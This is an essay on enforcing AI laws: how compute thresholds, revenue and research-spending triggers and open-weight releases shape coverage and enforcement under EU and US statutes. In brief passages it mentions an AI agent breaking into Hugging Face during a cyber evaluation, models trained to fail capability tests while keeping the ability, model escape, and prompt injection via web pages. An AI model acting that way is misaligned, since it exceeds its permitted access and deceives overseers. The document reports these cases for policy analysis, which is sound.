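# Enforcing rules on AI models: which models are covered, how compliance is checked, and the problem of open weights

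## What it means to regulate a model

An artificial intelligence model is a trained neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers and the arithmetic that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) passed laws that place duties on companies because of the models they train, and a bill in the US Congress would do the same nationally. The heaviest duties apply to a small number of very large models. To define this group, all four laws and the bill mainly use the amount of computation used in training.

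To enforce such a law, an official has to work out which models it covers and which company is responsible for each, find out what the company did, and have some way to make it act differently. Much of this is harder when a developer has published the model for anyone to copy and change.

### Model, system, developer, use

A chatbot on a company's website is an AI system, and the model is one part of it. The system also includes a standing set of instructions that the company places before every conversation, a filter that blocks some requests, and a search tool. The model is only the neural network, meaning its weights (the list of numbers) and the architecture that runs them. The company can replace the filter in an afternoon without changing the model, and it can use the same model in a coding assistant or a telephone service.

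The developer is whoever trained the model, which may not be the company behind the chatbot. A travel agency, for example, can rent a model from a developer and build its own chatbot on top. The use is separate from both the model and the system. One customer can use the chatbot to check the commas in a novel and another to mark school examinations, with no change to the model or the system.

A legislature can attach duties at any of these points. Under model-level regulation, the duties depend on a property of the model, such as its training compute or capabilities. Under entity-based regulation, they depend on a property of the developer, such as its revenue or research spending, and under use-based regulation, they depend on what the system is used for. The EU AI Act also has use-based rules. For example, it lists marking examinations as a high-risk use, whichever model does the marking.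 Statutes mix these approaches, and the American ones combine a compute test with a financial one.

Legislators do not always distinguish a model from a system. The recitals of the EU AI Act treat a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. California's law defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary of the bill before it passed. The distinction matters in testing because a chatbot's filter may block a dangerous request that the model alone would have answered.

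### Training and release

The developer starts with a network whose weights are random and feeds it text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. This process, called pre-training, runs over trillions of tokens and produces a network that can continue almost any text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in 2026, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

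A network that has only been pre-trained continues text well but is a poor assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Post-training turns it into something a company can sell. The developer trains the network further on written examples of good answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Much of a model's skill at long chains of reasoning comes from this stage, as does most of its tendency to refuse certain requests.

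Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller body of data. Developers do it during post-training, but a hospital can also do it if it wants a model to write in the style of its own records. Every round changes the weights, so the hospital ends up with a different list of numbers from the one it started with.

Developers let others use a model in two main ways. In the first, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. The developer can log the traffic, suspend an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API, and the altered weights stay on their servers too.

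The second way is an open-weight release, in which the developer posts the weights as a file that anyone can download, run and change. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk, although running it at a useful speed takes a server with several specialised chips. (An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because the developer may keep the training data and training code private.) Both routes count as deploying a model under the Illinois act, whose definition covers making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The developer has less control after an open-weight release, because it cannot recall downloaded copies the way it can switch off an API.

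### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The laws use this total, not FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

For a dense model, one in which every token passes through every weight, the usual estimate is

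training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the structure of a training step. To produce its prediction for one token, the network multiplies each weight by some incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per weight. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight contributed to the error. That requires two calculations, each about as long as the forward one, so it adds another 4 operations per weight.

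Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would take about 52 days to complete this training run. The total is more than three times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. EU law therefore presumes that the model belongs to the most serious class, but none of the US statutes in the table below covers it. To reach 10^26 with the same network, the developer would have to train on nearly 42 trillion tokens.

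This rough estimate depends on the model's design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so N counts only those. If our hypothetical model used 40 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, its file would be the same size, but training would have taken 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold.

The Illinois definition also counts the computation a developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that had used 3.6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training would cross the American threshold after another 6.4 × 10^25 of such work. This could happen months later, and people outside the company might not notice.

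### The five texts

The two figures are older than the laws that now use them. The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined that threshold with a training cost above $100 million. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, when only the largest models were thought to exceed it.

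The EU AI Act applies to any provider, its term for the party that places a model on the EU market. Its basic duties cover general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission treats training compute of about 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Providers of these models must mainly supply documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes systemic risk, its term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models, and the provider has further duties.

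The American texts call a covered model a "frontier model", meaning one that has broad training data and general abilities and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The California Legislature's 2025 bill SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then amended it to be close to California's law. A revenue test replaced a compute test for deciding who is a "large" developer, and the maximum fines fell by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million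 for a first violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has authority to write the detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

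The fifth text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is still a bill. It went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its draft text prints the threshold as "10✖26", which read literally is 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from one of the bill's two lead sponsors, gives the intended 10^26.

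| Law | Compute trigger | Second trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP: presumption of systemic risk | The Commission can designate other models for their capabilities or reach | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2, 2025 (models already on the market: from August 2, 2027); fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
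| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million, for the fuller duties | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million, for the fuller duties | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report incidents; file a disclosure statement | State Attorney General; Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Amendments signed March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
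| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million, for the fuller duties | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protection | State Attorney General; the emergency management agency receives filings | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Signed July 6, 2026; disclosure statement from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
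| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (as introduced) | Over 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion ("large"); over $5 billion and at least $10 billion ("very large") | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: framework, yearly audit, registration. Very large: assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months | Commerce Department; US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order; prison for wilful breach | Pending; its co-author is rewriting it |

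Most of the American duties concern what the statutes call catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover ordinary wrong answers from a chatbot, even expensive ones.

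The second trigger in the state laws determines which developers that have already crossed 10^26 operations face additional requirements, so it covers no additional models. In Illinois, a start-up with $20 million in revenue that trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations has to publish a basic transparency report and report a critical incident within 72 hours, but it needs no framework or audit. It may not face a fine either, because the main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. The federal bill would close that gap, since its civil penalty applies to any frontier developer.

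The maximum penalties are hard to compare because they are calculated differently. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a maximum of 3% of turnover is $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The federal bill also sets a maximum of $1 million per violation but counts each day as a separate violation, so a company that filed a report a month late could be fined about $30 million.

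How long the state laws stay as they are depends partly on Congress. The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which is most of what the three state laws do. On November 19 Trahan released an outline, but not a full text, under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so a rewritten version would probably have to be introduced as a new bill. Developers can satisfy the Illinois act by complying with a federal law instead, once the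 state agency designates that law as substantially equivalent.

### Four steps of enforcement

An enforcer has the same four tasks whichever text applies, and the example of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model shows where each can go wrong.

A regulator must first establish that the law covers a model. Anyone who holds the weights can count the parameters, but calculating the training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which is in the developer's records and not in the weights file. Regulators therefore depend largely on developers to come forward. The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will.

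The next step is attribution, which means identifying who is responsible for the model. This is simple when one company trained the model and runs the chatbot. It is harder when a second company has downloaded the weights, fine-tuned them and used the result in its own chatbot. Under the Commission's guideline, responsibility then depends on whether the second company used more than a third of the original training compute.

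The enforcer then has to verify the developer's conduct. It can check some of this from outside by sending the chatbot questions and reading the answers. But a good answer does not prove that the developer tested the model before release, or that it guards the weights against theft as its published framework describes. Those facts are recorded in internal documents or known to employees, which is why Illinois gives its auditors access to unredacted material.

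The last step is to compel a remedy. A fine works the same way for every kind of model, provided the company has assets within the court's reach, but the effect of an order to change or withdraw a model depends on how the model was released. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that offers the model only through an API can comply by shutting down its own servers, which cuts off every customer at once. If the developer has published the weights, copies on other people's machines will keep running even after it takes down its download page.

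## The case for regulating the model by its training compute

Regulators need a way to decide which models a law covers before anyone knows what those models can do. Defenders of compute thresholds think training compute is the best test available for this, and most claim little more than that. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that a threshold should identify the models that deserve closer scrutiny, and that any restrictions should depend on what that scrutiny finds.

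### Compute as a first filter

A model's pre-training loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers have found that loss falls fairly regularly as training compute rises, a pattern they call a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can also do more harm, because people can misuse it for more things and more people will be relying on it when it fails. Compute is therefore linked to risk, but only through loss and then capability, and each link is loose. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy".

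They defend regulating by training compute because the alternatives are harder to use. The table shows their ratings of five of the eleven metrics they compared. These ratings are initial judgments, not measurements.

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of dodging | Available before training | Outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
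| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Compute does worse than risk estimates in the first column, the one regulators care about most, but no other metric does as well across the other four columns.

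The developer of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model can calculate the total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP before training begins, so it can protect the weights against theft from the first day of training. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then the developer has spent the money and a thief may already have a copy.

Cutting compute to stay under a threshold also makes a model worse, unless the developer improves its methods. With a well-known capability test, a developer could instead train the model to fail while keeping the ability that the test is meant to detect.

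Outsiders can check the figure too, because cloud companies bill by the hour. The hypothetical training run would take 25 million chip-hours, and a cloud company could confirm that without seeing the model's design or its training data. This check is less useful for a developer that owns its chips, because no cloud company has billing records for it. At $1.80 an hour, the rent that Heim and Koessler assume for an Nvidia H100 chip, the run would cost $45 million, before salaries and earlier experiments. Few university laboratories or start-ups have that much to spend, so most of them fall below the threshold.

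*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, makes the legal case for compute thresholds. In its account, once a model crosses the threshold, the law presumes a higher risk of dangerous capabilities and requires more scrutiny. The advantage is that a company can tell in advance whether the law will apply to it, which it can't do if the answer depends on how a finished model performs in tests. The article suggests that a threshold could also help define vague phrases such as "advanced AI systems", which the G7's voluntary code of conduct uses. Even without a statutory threshold, a court might consider training compute when deciding whether a developer should have foreseen some harm.

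Another reason to test the largest models first, according to the article, is that abilities sometimes appear without much warning. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from the scoring, because steady improvement can look sudden if a test gives credit only for exactly correct answers. That may be true, but many dangerous tasks require an exactly correct answer, so a regulator would still be surprised.

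### What happens without a filter

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether the law should regulate models by their actual risks instead of the cost and computation used to train them. A month later, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answered that this would make regulation more burdensome, because testing for dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive. Without a filter such as a compute threshold, every new model would need the tests, including thousands that almost certainly can't help anyone build a weapon. Many start-ups, unlike OpenAI and Google, could not afford the testing.

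An article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, proposed that the government require tests on every model above a compute threshold, then restrict only those that did badly. The proposal was aimed at what the article called "anticipated" risks, from abilities that models did not yet have but might soon develop. Since the leading models of the time had used similar amounts of compute, a regulator could set the threshold just above that generation and test the next one. If the tests found nothing alarming, the regulator could raise the threshold and wait for the following generation.

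This is a good argument for having some filter, but it doesn't show that the filter has to be compute. A rule based on a developer's research spending would also spare start-ups. Transformer considers other filters, including the number of users and the money spent on a model, and objects that they track performance less well and that many are available only after release. Neither objection obviously applies to a developer's overall spending.

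### Why the model and not its use

A compute threshold makes sense only if the law should regulate models themselves. One reason to do so is that some dangers arise before a model is put to use. Someone could steal the weights during training, or a model could do damage while its developer is still testing it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a research organisation that investigated the break-in, reported that it happened during a cyber evaluation. A rule based on what customers do with a model would not have applied. The EU's risk-assessment duty, by contrast, applies throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the start of the main pre-training run.

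A general-purpose model also has no single use that a law could regulate. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary from 2026, compares a high-risk AI system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine that could go into many machines, civilian or military. Its example is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. That skill seems to have come from general programming ability, so a list of forbidden uses would not have identified the model in advance. The example supports regulating models, but it doesn't show whether compute is the right way to choose which ones.

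The other reason is practical. Suppose a model gives accurate advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, and 5,000 companies have built products on it. Each company could add a filter if it knew about the problem, but if one careless company didn't, people could still get the advice through its product. The developer can retrain the model once and fix all 5,000 products, as long as it still controls the copies they run on. It also knows far more about the model than its customers do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a particular responsibility because other companies need to understand a model before they can build on it safely.

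### The EU procedure, applied to one model

The EU has the most developed compute filter. The Commission's guidelines explain how it reads the relevant articles of the AI Act. They don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The invented model is a realistic test case for them, since Austria's regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press.

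A GPAI model is in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The hypothetical model is over the compute threshold, so the Act presumes it has these capabilities, and the extra duties apply without the Commission having to test the model.

**Notification.** According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider's two weeks to notify the Commission can begin before training does. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, and an estimate over the threshold starts the two-week period. The Commission could therefore be notified of the invented cluster's model before training begins, even though the run would pass 10^25 only on its fifteenth day. The notice must give the total to two significant digits, here 3.6 × 10^25,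 and explain how the provider calculated it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting, because any further training it does adds to the same model's total.

The developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence. If it used old training methods and the model turned out well behind the leaders, benchmark scores showing this would be the right kind of evidence, since the Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that moves with the field. The Commission would also consider how far the model is over the threshold. It would not accept good safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model that needs them still has the risk. The developer's duties continue unless and until the Commission says it agrees. After that, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change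 substantially.

This step does much to answer the complaint that compute is a crude proxy, since a developer covered by mistake can rebut the presumption. But its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the developer has to comply in the meantime.

The mixture-of-experts version of the invented model took only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption doesn't apply. The Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the model's capabilities and the number of users. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The duties start when the Commission informs the developer of the designation. After six months, the developer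 can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

The Commission can also designate a model if its developer crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission. The duties then apply from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission can fine the developer for failing to notify. Below the threshold, developers don't have to notify the Commission just because a model is very capable, so the Commission or its panel has to identify such models itself.

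The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 27, 2026 text of the Commission's *Article 51* page. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the invented model would lose the presumption, and the Commission would need other evidence to keep the model in the class. If the Commission lowered it to 10^24, the presumption would also cover the mixture-of-experts version.

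The threshold may need to be lowered as better training methods let developers get the same capabilities from less compute, or raised as cheaper chips bring more small developers over it. The Act mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as a ground for amendment, which Heim and Koessler suspect is a misunderstanding. More efficient hardware changes who can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, but it doesn't make that model more capable.

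### What defenders concede, and what would count against them

Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute. A biased hiring tool needs rules about hiring, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one. They also accept that a threshold misses some specialised models. The Institute for Law and AI's article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that researchers repurposed to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many laboratories. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for these tools.

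Progress in training methods is a more serious problem because it affects the models that the threshold is meant for. The Institute's article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, three years would bring four doublings, so a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023 with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the EU threshold. Defenders can reply that the threshold is for spotting dangerous abilities when they first appear, which should happen in the largest models. Transformer explicitly leaves aside what to do once those abilities spread to smaller ones. That limits the claim a good deal, since an ability to help with weapons is still dangerous when smaller models gain it three years later.

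Defenders also disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, while the EU and Illinois add later training. Heim and Koessler left out fine-tuning because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most 14% in the large models that they knew of. They accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, but did not expect it to let a small model overtake one with vastly more pre-training. Transformer, writing after OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, was less sure. It suggested counting reinforcement learning, or even the compute a model uses to answer questions. If reinforcement learning now takes a large share of the total, the practical case for leaving it out is much weaker.

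More recent versions of the case are also cautious. In 2025 the European Commission called a criterion that includes compute "the most suitable approach at present" for identifying GPAI models, and said it might use benchmarks later. In 2026 Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had called for firm enforcement, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models, without insisting on compute as the way to identify them.

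The case for regulating by training compute would be much weaker if evidence showed that the link between compute and risk had broken suddenly, with models below the threshold matching the best ones above it. Heim and Koessler expect the link to weaken slowly, which would give regulators time to adjust. Evidence that developers can hide large training runs would also weaken the case. A quick and reliable capability test would weaken the argument from cost, because a regulator could then afford to test small models too. But the test would require a trained model, so compute would keep its advantage for any duty that has to start before training.

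## The case for regulating the developer instead

Developers set their research budgets, like their training compute, before a model exists, so a law could cover every company whose budget is large enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the main argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They make two proposals, which a legislature could adopt separately. The first is that a characteristic of the company, such as its spending, should trigger the law. The second is that the duties should cover the company's risky activities as a whole, including its security, hiring and private use of its own models.

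Both proposals concern only the most advanced general-purpose AI, which by their estimate five to ten American companies develop. Both also reject laws governing how AI is used as the main approach, partly because users can do little about dangers that arise in training.

### What rules about models leave out

A developer can make an AI system more capable without changing any of its models by adding scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes or hand work to other models. Suppose a developer runs 50 copies of a model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and gives each copy part of a hacking job. The model stays under the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP however many copies are running. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unwise to assume that dozens or hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model.

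Models can also be dangerous in combination. In one example, a company has a highly capable agent that has no unpublished information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Tests on each model separately might find nothing alarming, but the agent could do serious harm if it could query the weaker model.

Some failures have little to do with a model's properties. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own model. A company might fail to properly vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or it might quietly abolish the internal procedure that guards against such sabotage. Rules about how the company tests or releases its models would not cover any of these cases. Regulating dangerous training methods directly would require legislators to describe the methods in the statute, which could help the people trying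 to steal them.

Internal use is a less convincing example. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the developer's trading strategies, staff and other software. A rule that applied only on release wouldn't cover this, but a model-based law can apply before release. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, according to AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

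All of this supports company-wide duties more than a company-based trigger. A legislature could use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to choose which companies to cover, then regulate their hiring and security. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, but they would rather drop the compute test because it would require regulators to settle many disputed questions about how to count compute.

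### Banks and drugs

The case for a company-based trigger is that companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, other leading developers soon built their own, and compute thresholds designed for older methods became harder to apply. A spending threshold would probably have covered much the same companies before and after this shift. Legislators without a technical background can also understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

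Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American drug law regulates each drug, because development takes years and the manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. Financial regulation often depends on the institution, including its size, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight.

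A model that a company offers through an API is more like the bank's product. Users find new ways around its refusals, attackers hide instructions in web pages it reads, and someone may slip harmful text into the data for its next round of training. The developer has to keep watching for these problems as long as the model is in service. An open-weight release is closer to selling a drug, except that buyers can alter the product.

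Regulating the company would also avoid some arguments about what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report before a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, and it leaves large developers to explain how they decide what is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at fixed intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models, and report major decisions in between. Reporting would then not depend on whether an update produced a new model, though regulators would still have to decide which capabilities and decisions were major.

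### The $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute. It defines "covered artificial intelligence research and development" as work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data. The work must have the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning or adaptability at least comparable to a typical human's. A company is a covered developer if it spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the $1 billion figure as illustrative. A legislature could change it, count only spending on compute, or also require a large training run.

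This is a high threshold. At the chip speed and the $1.80 an hour assumed earlier for the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, $1 billion would buy about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times the American compute threshold. Few companies would spend all of it on one training run, since they also pay for salaries and failed experiments. But a company could use well over 10^26 FLOP to train a model and still not be covered by the law.

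As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies, while companies below a fixed spending threshold can buy more compute. If the price of an operation halved, $1 billion would buy 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A fixed spending threshold therefore keeps the number of covered companies small, as Ball and Ramakrishnan intend, but it also lets uncovered companies build better and better models.

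### How SB 53 combines the two

California's SB 53 came to combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold as it moved through the legislature. An earlier draft covered any developer that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. In its July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million so that the bill would not overburden small start-ups. According to the committee's September analysis, the threshold was by then $500 million, and developers below it had lighter duties instead of none.

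Under the enacted text, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. None of this requires a safety test. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and must not retaliate against safety staff who disclose serious dangers.

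A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and makes sure its staff follow the framework. Its report on each model must summarise the risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These duties cover some, but not all, of the company-wide matters that Ball and Ramakrishnan care about. For example, the framework must cover the theft of weights, but the list of required topics doesn't mention the theft of training methods.

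Maldonado writes in a Center for Data Innovation commentary, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, that New York's RAISE Act also covered distilled models until the state amended it to follow California's law. Distilled models learn from another model's outputs.

### Four developers

The table shows how these triggers apply to four invented companies. Each offers its model in the EU, and no other company controls any of them.

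| Developer | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Annual covered research | SB 53 | $1 billion research trigger | EU presumption of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm with a small, capable model | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | $40 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered | No |
| Start-up with a very large training run | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 million | $400 million | Lighter duties | Not covered | Yes |
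| Well-funded laboratory with little revenue | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $5 million | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Covered | Yes |
| Foreign developer that gives its weights away | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $300 million | $600 million | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |

None of the four faces SB 53's full duties, because those require both a large training run and a large revenue.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's real example of a small but capable model is OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less compute than SB 1047's threshold. The $1 billion trigger covers the hypothetical large firm regardless of the size of its models. SB 53 would cover the firm if it also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, but the framework and reporting requirements would apply only to that larger model. SB 53's protection for employees is broader, because once a company counts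 as a frontier developer, its safety staff can report catastrophic risks from any of its general-purpose models, including small ones.

At the same chip prices, the start-up's training run would cost about $250 million, and its total research spending of $400 million is far below $1 billion. As in Illinois, it has to publish a short report, but the main civil penalty applies only to large developers. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue the start-up.

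The laboratory has $2 billion a year to spend on research, more than enough to pay for a safety framework and outside tests, but SB 53 treats it like the start-up because it has almost no revenue. The result would change if a parent company with $30 billion in revenue controlled it, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's summary, suggests that affiliates may include major investors. But the statute requires control, so an investor with a 10% stake and no other power over the laboratory would probably not count.

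Neither American trigger covers the foreign developer, although its model took more compute than the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter one. The lower European threshold does cover it. If the developer's research spending doubled to $1.2 billion, it would cross the $1 billion line, but an American regulator would need its accounts to prove that, and a foreign company with no American office might refuse to provide them. Enforcing a compute threshold also depends on company records, which the developer might similarly withhold.

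The pending FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. This test has odd results for two of these companies. If their figures stayed the same for three years, the start-up would have $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending, so the framework and audit duties would apply to it. They would not apply to the laboratory, which would have spent $6 billion but earned only $15 million. Dropping the revenue test would correct this without affecting companies that spend little on AI.

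### Dangerous models from small companies

The main objection to regulating developers by size is that a small company can build a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, made this point three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper appeared. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups cited the same passage in opposing SB 53, arguing that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size".

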